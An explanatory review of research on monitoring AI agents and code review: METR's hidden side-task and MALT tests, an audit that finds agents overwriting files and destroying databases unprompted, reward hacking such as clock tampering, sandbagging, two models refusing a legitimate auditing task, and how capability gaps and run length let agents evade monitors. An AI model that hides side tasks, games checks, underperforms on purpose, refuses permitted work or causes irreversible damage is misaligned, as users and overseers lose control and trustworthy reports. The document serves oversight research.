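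On a smaller set of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step 17.0% of the time when it read the whole run at once, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found it 7.5% of the time. With the new method, which organizes the evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol found it 30.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 27.0%. Using the new method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash therefore raised accuracy more than replacing it with the stronger model did.

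People also find this task hard. When two annotators independently marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then resolved disagreements and removed ambiguous runs, so the final labels should be more reliable than one person's answer. Still, a score of 30% seems less poor given how often two people disagree. If people disagree more about longer runs, measured accuracy could also fall with run length even if the monitors' ability does not.

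### Damage in runs that succeed

The Traverse researchers also had AI models audit all 2,518 runs in their wider collection for unsafe actions, including successful ones. The main auditing model identified 65 unsafe actions, many of them late in long runs when the agent was short of room. They included 19 overwritten files, 17 data deletions and 13 destroyed databases.

None of these actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Between 3 and 14 of the runs that solved their task contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two AI models judged them. The true number could be higher, because a keyword search selected the candidates for the audit.

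Of the 65 actions, 54% occurred at steps that human labelers marked as correct. Their labels record whether a step helped or hurt the task, and deleting someone's data may do neither. A monitor that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore approve many of the harmful actions.

### A small model trained to find mistakes

The same researchers trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to judge every step of a run. They first trained it to imitate analyses that another model had written with access to the correct labels. They then had Scout produce its own verdicts and rewarded those that matched the labels.

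On failed runs, 70% of Scout's reward came from multiplying the share of correct steps it approved by the share of wrong steps it caught. The other 30% depended on whether its overall verdict was right. Because most steps are correct, the researchers multiplied the two shares to avoid rewarding Scout for approving everything. Doing so scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the shares would give (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Approving 90% of correct steps and catching 60% of wrong ones scores 0.54.

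Scout located first mistakes far better than the general-purpose models did, including in science, which it was not trained on. This suggests that missing evidence in the transcripts does not fully explain the larger models' poor results.

The researchers also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of about five tasks. On 500 software tasks, the rates were 78.0% for Scout and 77.4% for the next best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, a difference of about three tasks.

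Choosing between attempts at the same task is easier than monitoring in one respect. The monitor only has to rank the attempts, so it doesn't need a threshold that works for both easy and hard tasks, or for both short and long runs.

### Hidden side tasks

Most of the failures in these benchmarks were honest mistakes. In January 2026, METR published early results from a test of concealment, in which agents worked on a main task while trying to complete an unrelated side task unnoticed. The monitors knew only about the main task. They estimated the probability that the agent in each run was doing something else, and METR set the thresholds so that they flagged 5% of runs without a side task.

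METR found no convincing link between how long the main task takes a person and how easily monitors caught the side task. This is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because there were only six main tasks and three of them were versions of the same puzzle. The shortest takes a person about two minutes, and the longest takes four hours according to METR's text or eight according to its table.

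METR thinks limitations of the test probably hid any trend, partly because the agents rarely tried strategies elaborate enough for length to affect them. Its researchers noticed while reading the transcripts that some middling monitors missed side tasks more often when the main task was longer. The padded transcripts showed that added length alone can worsen monitors' performance.

### The gap between agent and monitor

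The relative capability of the agent and the monitor made a clearer difference in METR's test. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time. Monitors with longer horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer horizons completed more of them undetected.

When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the share of runs that escaped notice rose with the ratio

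agent's time horizon / monitor's time horizon

An agent with a two-hour horizon and a monitor with a 30-minute one would have a ratio of 4. Part of the trend may reflect the agents' skill at the side task, because METR counted a run as uncaught only if the agent completed that task. An agent too weak to complete it therefore made the monitor look better.

Monitors caught more side tasks when they could see the agent's reasoning. They caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks without its reasoning and 80% with it. These are METR's figures after a July 2026 correction, but the study's summary still describes the gain as more than 50 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose less, from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning.

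Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the capability gap in four games between a monitor and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The monitor's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − monitor's score)/400))

At equal scores the chance is 50%. If the opponent is 200 points ahead, it is 24%.

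The effect of general capability on these scores depended on the game. In debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. When the opponent hid malicious behavior in a program, general capability helped the opponent more than the monitor, because stronger models more often wrote hidden code that worked. Working code from a stronger model was no more likely to escape notice than working code from a weaker one.

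Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a whole chain of monitors would succeed if each one oversaw the next, stronger model, up to a model 400 points more capable than the first monitor. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate and 9% to 14% in the other three games. These estimates assume that the measured trends continue and that one failure anywhere breaks the chain.

People probably give their longest tasks to their strongest agents, so a test of how task length affects monitoring would have to use the same agent and monitor throughout, and many more tasks than METR had.

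### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

METR (2025) also created MALT, a set of 10,919 labeled transcripts, to measure how well monitors detect reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking is when an agent gets a better score by bypassing or ignoring the rules of the task, and sandbagging is when it deliberately performs below its ability.

In the 103 runs with reward hacking, the agent did it without being prompted to. METR found no severe sandbagging in ordinary runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove references to those instructions from the reasoning. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Monitors sometimes missed obvious cases. One gave the lowest possible suspicion score to a run in which the agent had tampered with the clock used to measure its program's speed.

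A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best now caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. Hall and Thompson had kept the instructions close to METR's original wording to make the results comparable, and they suspect that different wording would have avoided the refusals.

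The catch rate for sandbagging had barely changed, although the monitors were a year newer. One likely reason is that reward hacking usually leaves a trace in the agent's code, while an agent that pretends to be weaker may produce a transcript that looks like an honest failure. METR expects that some sandbagging can be found only by comparing an agent's results across many tasks. Real sandbagging may also be harder to catch than these examples, which were often obvious.

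Neither result measures how well a monitor reads one long transcript. METR split transcripts into chunks and repeated the first five messages in each, so that every chunk included the task.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, because raising the catch rate also produces more false alarms. They consider the models very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. If the monitor's error rates are known, the estimate is simple:

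share of bad runs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If a monitor catches 80% of bad runs, wrongly flags 5% of good runs, and flags 8% of all runs, we can infer that 4% of runs are bad without identifying which ones.

This works only if the error rates stay the same on the runs being studied. Suppose a company measures them on short runs and then applies the monitor to long ones, where the false-alarm rate is 8%. If the monitor flags 8% of the long runs, the company will again estimate that 4% are bad, when the correct estimate is zero. It would need to check a labeled sample of long runs before relying on the figure.

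## Code review by people and by models

Most software teams have a second developer read each change to a program before it takes effect. The author submits the change, which may touch one file or hundreds, with a short description. The reviewer sees the old and new versions of each file side by side and comments on particular lines. The author revises the change, and the two repeat this until the reviewer approves it or the author gives up. GitHub, the most widely used site for this work, calls a submitted change a pull request.

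Programmers have reviewed one another's code since at least the 1970s, at first in formal meetings, so code review has a far longer record than the monitoring of AI agents. That record includes failures, because when someone fixes a bug, researchers can often trace the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them and the review that let them through. Such failures are common. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved.

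### Security defects in Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. They drew on more than 400,000 reviews from eight years of Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They found 516 reviews that caught a defect by searching reviewers' comments for 105 security-related keywords and reading the results. They found 374 reviews that missed one by tracing 239 known security defects back to the reviews that had approved the faulty code.

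Medical researchers call this a case-control design. It can't give a catch rate, because the researchers collected the catches and the misses separately. It can show which features of a review went with catching the defect, expressed as odds ratios. The odds of detection are the number of defects caught divided by the number missed, and a ratio below 1 means that the odds fall as the feature increases. Nine features made a significant difference:

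| Feature | Odds ratio for detection | Share of deviance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Directories in the change | 0.76 | 16.2% |
| Reviewer's past reviews, in total | 0.99 | 8.6% |
| Reviewer's share of past reviews of the file | 1.83 | 7.1% |
| The change fixes a bug | 4.55 | 5.5% |
| Past changes to the file | 0.97 | 3.3% |
| Comments on the file | 0.98 | 2.2% |
| Duration of the review | 1.01 | 2.0% |
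| Past reviews between author and reviewer | 1.01 | 1.2% |
| Complexity of the file's control flow | 1.12 | 1.0% |

Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits the data, so the last column roughly shows how much each feature helped predict the outcome. The odds ratios are hard to compare because the features have different units. For example, one more directory is a much bigger step than one more past review.

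The number of directories was the best predictor. If a reviewer had an even chance of catching a defect, an odds ratio of 0.76 would lower that chance to about 43%. But the numbers of directories, files and changed lines were so closely correlated that Paul and colleagues kept only the number of directories in their model. Their result therefore can't separate the effect of a change's spread from the effect of its size.

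Detection was higher in code with more complex control flow. This was measured by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which rises with every added condition or loop. Paul and colleagues included it because they expected complex files to be harder to understand. Perhaps reviewers slow down when code looks difficult, while a change spread over ten directories can look easy in each of them. The effect was the weakest of the nine, but it was in the opposite direction to the effect of directories, and a single "complexity" score would have hidden this difference.

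Reviewers also caught some kinds of defect much more often than others. They caught all 53 uses in the sample of functions known to be dangerous, which a reviewer can spot in one line. They caught 3 of 65 defects in which the program used a resource after releasing it, which a reviewer can find only by following the resource through other code. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers are more likely to miss defects that require wide context. Race conditions, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another, don't fit this explanation well, because reviewers caught 73 of 83.

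The sampling may exaggerate these contrasts. The search keywords included "race" and the names of several dangerous functions, so the search was well suited to finding reviews that caught those defects. A dangerous function that reviewers missed would enter the sample only if someone later reported it as a security defect. The model also did not include the type of defect. If changes to many directories tend to contain types that are harder to spot, the number of directories would predict misses even if it didn't make a given defect harder to see.

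### The same mistake in small and large changes

An experiment can avoid this problem by planting the same kind of mistake in changes of different sizes. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 developers, most of them professionals, review three changes to a text editor. Most of the bugs in the changes were planted. The first change had 31 lines in two files. The other two came in random order and had 233 and 490 lines, each across seven files.

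The developers found 59% of the bugs in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. Because the bugs differed, the researchers also compared one mistake, a function call with two values in the wrong order. For example, a function that moves a column might expect the old position first, while the call supplies the new one first. Neither piece of code looks wrong alone, so the reviewer has to compare them.

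In the small change, 38 of the 50 developers (76%) found the swapped values. The 490-line change contained two such mistakes, and developers found each 32% to 40% of the time. Of the 25 developers who reviewed the large change directly after the small one, 10 found the swap in the small change but missed the first swap in the large one, and nobody did the reverse.

The small change always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the drop in detection, though developers did about equally well on the swaps whether the 490-line change came second or third. Another 37 developers dropped out during the large reviews. They had done worse on the small change than those who stayed, so the results may understate how much an average developer's detection would fall. The experiment measured only the bugs that developers found, so it can't show whether their false alarms also changed.

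Some of the bugs were delocalized defects, which are impossible or much harder to find without combining information from several parts of the code. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested whether finding these defects places a particular demand on working memory, the short-term store that people use while thinking. They measured working memory in 45 of the developers by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. Developers with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects, with a rank correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. For other defects the correlation was −0.01.

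The relation is weak and the group was small, but the result fits the idea that interacting parts make review difficult in a different way than the amount of code does. There is less evidence that large changes overload working memory. If they did, developers with low working memory scores should have shown the largest drop in performance between the small change and the large ones, but the researchers found no significant sign of that.

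### Less time or less ability

Reviewers may miss more in a large change because they can't keep track of it, or because they put less effort into each part. More time or more reviewers might solve the second problem but not necessarily the first. The average review times in the experiment show that developers did spend much less time on each line of the large changes:

| Change | Lines shown | Time | Seconds per line | Bugs found |
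|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 minutes | 16 | 59% |
| Large, new feature | 233 | 26.9 minutes | 7 | 35% |
| Large, reorganized code | 490 | 23.9 minutes | 3 | 35% |

Some of this difference is harmless. The first review included time to get used to the program and the review tool, and much of the 490-line change was code that had only moved. Lines also differ in how much attention they need. *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* (Baum, Herbold and Schneider, 2018) found that reviewers at one German software company could have skipped 23% of the changed lines of Java and missed only about 1% of their remarks.

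Review time does seem to matter, though. In the experiment, it was the best predictor of how many bugs a developer found, with about one more bug for every extra 15 minutes. More motivated developers may take longer and read more carefully, so extra time might not help everyone by that much. The Chromium OS result on duration is weaker evidence, because it covers the whole span of a review, including any time when nobody was reading.

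The results for the swapped values suggest that lack of time does not fully explain the misses. Developers spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second. If lack of time had caused most of the misses, they should have found fewer swaps in the second review. Those who reviewed the 490-line change first found its two swaps 36% and 32% of the time, and those who reviewed it second found them 40% and 32% of the time. With only 25 developers in each group, however, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of time.

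Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli say they can't tell whether overload or reduced effort caused the decline. A better test would give people the same time per line on small and large changes. At 16 seconds a line, the 490-line change would take more than two hours. Reading a change well may also require an overview before the details. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking experiments in which people who spent longer on a first reading of all the code found the defect faster afterwards. That first reading takes longer when the change is large, so people are more tempted to skip it.

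### Files at the end of the list

Attention also varies within a single change. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz et al., 2022) tested whether this affects what they find. The researchers had 106 people review a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions, which differed only in that those two files were swapped, so everyone read the same amount of code.

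One bug was an overlooked case in a discount rule. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The second bug was a missing instruction that let the program continue into the wrong branch. People found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which suggests reduced attention. Most participants thought the order of the files had not affected them.

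Fregnan and colleagues report the first result as 64% lower odds of detecting a bug in the last file. The probability of detection fell by about 41%, from 61% to 36%, but later papers sometimes misreport it as falling by 64%.

They also analyzed 219,476 pull requests and found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and whether the file contained tests. Comments are only an indirect sign of how closely someone read a file, since a reviewer may read good code carefully and have nothing to say.

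Two 2026 papers on file order have the same authors but report separate studies. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best, and 63.9% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs. These are opinions, and most participants in the earlier experiment had misjudged how file position affected their own work.

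The other study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), looked for the effect in 330,343 pull requests. It counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix to it. The share of files with hidden bugs rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in 30th. However, the average position of buggy files differed from that of other files by only 0.044 standard deviations. Position is also confounded with size, because only a large pull request has a 30th file.

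The number of files had a less consistent effect. More than 60% of files in changes of two or three files later needed a fix, compared with 35% in changes of ten files and over 59% in changes of 20 or more. The researchers suggest that small changes give reviewers too little context and large ones too much to read. Their measure of bugs is too rough to support this well, because it relies on words such as "bug" or "fix" in developers' notes and classifies 57% of the files as buggy. A file that developers change constantly may also be more likely to need a fix, however good the review.

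The effect on comments was clearer. Each additional file in a change reduced any given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a 12-file change are less than half those in a three-file change.

### The advice to review 200 to 400 lines

Developers often hear that they should keep a change below 200 to 400 lines. The numbers come from a study that Smart Bear, a company that sells review software, ran at Cisco in 2005 and 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that 50 developers did 2,500 reviews over ten months, covering 3.2 million lines of code. Defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. The article calls 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

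Defects per thousand lines is a poor measure of how well people review. Suppose reviewers find two defects in a 100-line change and four in a 1,000-line change. The rate drops from 20 per thousand lines to 4, but the reviewers may have found every defect in both changes if most of the larger one was routine. The study couldn't count the defects its reviewers missed, so it couldn't calculate the share they caught.

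The article also advises against reviewing for more than an hour. It gets this limit by dividing the 400-line maximum by a recommended speed of 400 lines an hour. It then treats the limit's agreement with other research on concentration as support for the study. The time limit may be sensible, but this calculation adds no evidence for the line limit.

Smart Bear had a commercial interest in the results, since the Cisco developers used its product, Code Collaborator, and the company did the analysis. The article says it is not a sales pitch and refers readers to a Smart Bear book for the statistical methods. The software developer Conley wrote in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the book's chapter on the study seemed "a bit like a sales pitch". Still, the experiment with planted bugs supports the general claim that people review small changes better.

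The evidence does not support a threshold of 200 or 400 lines. Developers found only 35% of the bugs in the 233-line change, which is within the recommended range, and the same share in the 490-line change. The file-order experiment used fewer than 300 lines, yet reviewers were much less likely to find one bug when it was in the last file. Splitting a change whose parts depend on one another also removes context that the reviewer needs, as happens when an AI monitor judges too small a unit. Changes that combine unrelated work are the safest to split, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* identifies such changes as an obstacle to finding defects.

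### Reviewing code that AI wrote

AI agents have greatly increased the amount of code that people have to review. OpenAI's Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Studies disagree on whether AI-written changes are larger than human ones or smaller and more focused. Several use the same dataset but reach different results depending on which agents and projects they include.

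Developers describe problems besides size. In interviews and a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), they attributed tired reviewers and shallow or missed reviews to the volume of changes and to code authors who take too little responsibility for what their AI tools produce. In the survey, 40% said they saw subtly incorrect code more often since developers began writing with AI. For code that duplicated something already in the program, 39% reported an increase and 26% a decrease. A reviewer has to know the rest of the program to notice duplication.

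Reviewers seem to be more cautious with AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept changes without further explanation once the automated tests had passed. For reorganized code that should behave as before, 146 people were less willing if AI had written it and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. The survey did not measure whether reviewers who ask for more explanation catch more bugs or just delay more good changes.

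The size of the surrounding program may also affect what a reviewer needs to know. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analyzed 92,042 review comments on agent-written changes and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many references. The odds that a comment named outside code were 1.35 times as high in a program with ten times as many files, and changes written by people showed a similar pattern.

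### AI models as reviewers

The steepest reported decline with size comes from a weak test. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, had five models review 150 code changes. These are the F1 scores, which combine precision and catch rate, for the best of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Lines in the change | Number of changes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10–50 | 10 | 0.800 |
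| 50–150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 |

The score drops sharply at around 50 lines, which is also where the changes switch from almost all artificial to all real. The researchers made 100 of the changes by inserting familiar bugs into short pieces of code, none with more than 40 lines. The other 50 were real bug fixes from open-source projects. The 48 changes in the two larger size groups must therefore all be real, and all but two of those in the smaller size groups must be artificial.

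The reference answers for the real changes were also unreliable. A program marked the places each fix changed as the bugs to find, but real fixes often include formatting and unrelated cleanup, so a longer fix would contain more "bugs" that no good reviewer would report. Haiku scored 0.066 on these changes and 0.364 on a different set of 50 real changes, for which people had selected the expected comments. One of the researchers works for VibeOps, which makes a code review tool, and the models used that tool's instructions.

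A much larger test also found that AI reviewers do worse on larger changes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from private ones, each with a bug that people had found and fixed. The median open-source change altered 189 lines. An AI agent reviewed each change and ranked its comments by severity. It could search the whole program but wasn't told that there was a bug. The researchers counted a bug as caught if it appeared in the top five comments.

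In July 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the open-source bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change took effect, and 64.2% of those discovered only afterward. The second figure is encouraging for oversight, because the people who reviewed the change had missed those bugs.

Yang, He and colleagues then modeled which features of a change predicted whether a bug would be detected. The agents were less effective on larger and more varied changes, and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. They also did worse on changes that were bug fixes, where the reviewers at Chromium OS had done much better, perhaps because people read a change more carefully when it is labeled a bug fix.

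The limit of five comments could explain part of a decline in scores as changes get larger. A large change may contain several real bugs, and an agent that reports five of them gets no credit if it ranks the bug known to the researchers sixth. Every change in the test also had a known bug, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for good changes.

Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the private projects. Far more of the bugs in those projects were impossible to infer from the changed lines alone, which explains part of the drop. The models' training data may also have included some of the open-source projects, but it can't have included the private code.

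AI reviewers, like people, sometimes miss bugs because they don't search thoroughly enough. Half of Opus 5's reviews ended within 35 turns, and half of GPT-5.6 Sol's within 17. Instructions that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. Raising a model's reasoning effort increased its catch rate from 36% to 57%, but at 23 times the cost. Even so, the agents sometimes relied on a misleading description of a change or failed to account for how the rest of the program behaved.

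AI review doesn't automatically make human reviewers better. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), projects accepted changes of average size faster when GitHub's Copilot had reviewed them, but this advantage shrank as the amount of added code grew. The shrinking advantage suggests that people still had much of the work to do on the largest changes, though acceptance speed doesn't measure how many bugs got through.

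## Approval and monitoring of agents in daily use

Code reviewers usually judge a finished change, but a person who supervises an agent may have to make decisions while it works. The agent asks permission to run a command, waits for an answer, and soon asks again. Classic experiments suggest that even when the task is simple, people get worse at this kind of job because it is long and bad actions are rare. Companies now give much of the work to AI monitors. In most monitoring failures whose cause is public, nobody was checking the runs in question.

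*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet, and it needs permission to do anything outside. It asked for permission 720 times, about once every 14 actions. An AI reviewer refused seven of these requests. If those refusals were right and the reviewer missed nothing, a person doing the same job would have had to read about 100 harmless requests for each one worth refusing.

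### Long watches

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step per second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer moved two steps at once, which happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

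The task stayed equally simple throughout, so complexity can't explain the decline. Most of the decline came early, and performance in the second hour was only slightly worse than at the end of the first.

When people miss more signals over time, they may have become less able to notice them or just less ready to report them. Raja Parasuraman's *Memory load and event rate control sensitivity decrements in sustained attention* (1979) found that people became less able to notice signals when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with something held in memory. Otherwise, they missed more mostly because they grew more reluctant to report.

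A supervisor also has to compare each request with what they remember of the original instructions and the agent's actions since. A complex task gives them more to remember, so their attention might decline faster. But these experiments involved watching for simple signals, which is very different from following a coding session, so they can't show how large that effect would be.

### Rare targets

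Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested rarity separately in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to checking X-rays of luggage. The images were equally difficult throughout, but the share that contained a tool varied:

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People gave up searching sooner when the tools they were looking for were rare. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that false alarms fell as misses rose, so most of the change was in the threshold for reporting a target. Short periods with many targets and immediate feedback brought the threshold back down.

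In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer refused about 1% of requests, the same share as in the hardest version of this experiment. The 30% miss rate doesn't apply to commands, because people read them rather than search them by eye, but the pressure to answer "fine" is similar.

People can also miss more bad actions in longer runs because those actions are rarer. A single bad action is ten times rarer in a run of 1,000 actions than in a run of 100. A higher miss rate in the longer run may therefore be due to this rarity rather than to dependencies between the steps.

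### Automation that usually works

People also check less carefully when a machine usually gets things right. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft, which meant keeping it on course, managing its fuel and watching its engine gauges. An automatic system corrected most of the engine faults, and the people had to correct the ones it missed.

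Participants whose system had constant reliability caught only about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 82%. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the faults in both conditions.

So the over-trust depended on having other work to do. In a 1996 experiment in which the automation failed only once, Molloy and Parasuraman again found that fewer people noticed the failure when they were also doing other tasks. This bears more directly on complexity than the effects of duration and rarity do, though the complexity was in the supervisor's job rather than in the task being monitored. A person running several agents at once, as OpenAI's researchers often do, has a similar job even if each agent's task is simple.

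Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined how automation affects operators over months and years. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave people the rest, typically the unusual failures. But operators get less practice as the system becomes more reliable, and those who only watch lose the skills they would need to take over and no longer have a detailed picture of what the system is doing.

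Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person or takes more into account, so an operator can't check its decisions in real time by working through them independently. This argument is directly about complexity, since the more factors a decision depends on, the less of it a person can verify before it takes effect. But Bainbridge reasoned from experience with industrial plants and aircraft, and the paper doesn't measure how many errors operators miss.

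### What changes when the machine is an agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this older research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper relies on other people's findings, and they did not test any supervisors.

One argument is that people who keep receiving approval requests develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The person approving is usually also the user, who wants the job finished. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user has to remember the plan and the earlier actions while judging the next one. Repetition would cause fatigue even on easy tasks, but the burden on memory should grow with complexity.

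The evidence for lasting harm to people's skills is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' self-reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows whether a supervisor would overlook a dangerous command. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who relies on passing tests would not notice that an agent had loosened one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, says that most work on AI oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

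Users who approve fewer of an agent's actions can still monitor it closely. In Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching for problems, although the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

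Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop when a developer trains an agent on users' approvals. Tired users might approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training would reward the agent for producing more of them, which would make careful checking even less likely. Each step is plausible, but the paper presents the loop as a risk and doesn't measure it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as it goes. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation, and the changing habits of Claude Code users suggest that some adaptation is already happening.

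Two of the paper's proposals would help show whether complexity makes supervisors less reliable. An organization could record whether people spend longer on a request when the agent's work is more complex. It could also plant known errors in the work to measure how often people catch them in daily use. If it planted the same errors in simple and complex tasks, it could compare the two catch rates. These rates would probably be somewhat higher than the rate for real errors, because planting errors means people encounter them more often.

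The paper also recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all of it. Han and colleagues' poor results for batches are only weak evidence against this, because their monitors had to approve actions before seeing the outcomes of earlier ones. Under the paper's recommendation, the reviewer would see a completed change, but too late to prevent any harm the agent did while making it.

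### A second agent as approver

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which replaces most human approvals in Codex with a second agent. Before that, users could either approve requests by hand, which was tiring and stopped long runs, or give Codex full access. Trębacz and colleagues say this choice encouraged bad habits. Some users wrote rules so broad that they let a whole class of programs run outside the sandbox, and others approved commands whose consequences they didn't fully understand.

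With Auto-review, Codex still works inside the sandbox and has to ask before crossing its boundary. The second agent judges the request by the user's intent, the security policy, the environment and the likely effect. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex looks for a safer way or stops to ask the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review* changes only who reviews a request, not what the sandbox allows.

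In the snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After four of the seven refusals, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore had to consider three requests instead of 720. Those three should also be much more likely to deserve a refusal, which reduces the problem of rare targets. Bainbridge's problem may get worse, because the requests arrive after long stretches of work that the user probably hasn't followed.

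OpenAI tested the reviewer, a version of GPT-5.4 set to do little reasoning, in several ways:

| Test cases | What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | Share the reviewer also approved | 99.1% |
| Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Share refused | 90.3% |
| Artificial cases of an agent following malicious instructions in material it read | Share refused | 99.3% |
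| Bad runs from the hard part of MonitoringBench | Share with at least one action refused | 96.1% |

The 99.3% rate covers three kinds of attack: running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

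The MonitoringBench result is the hardest to interpret because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it. As with any monitor that judges one action at a time, false alarms add up over a run. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 0.9% of harmless requests, as the first test suggests, it would refuse something in about 60% of harmless runs with 100 requests. A long bad run could therefore count as caught only because the reviewer refused a harmless action in it. Working out how much of the 96.1% comes from correctly recognizing bad actions would require the share of harmless runs of the same length in which the reviewer refused something.

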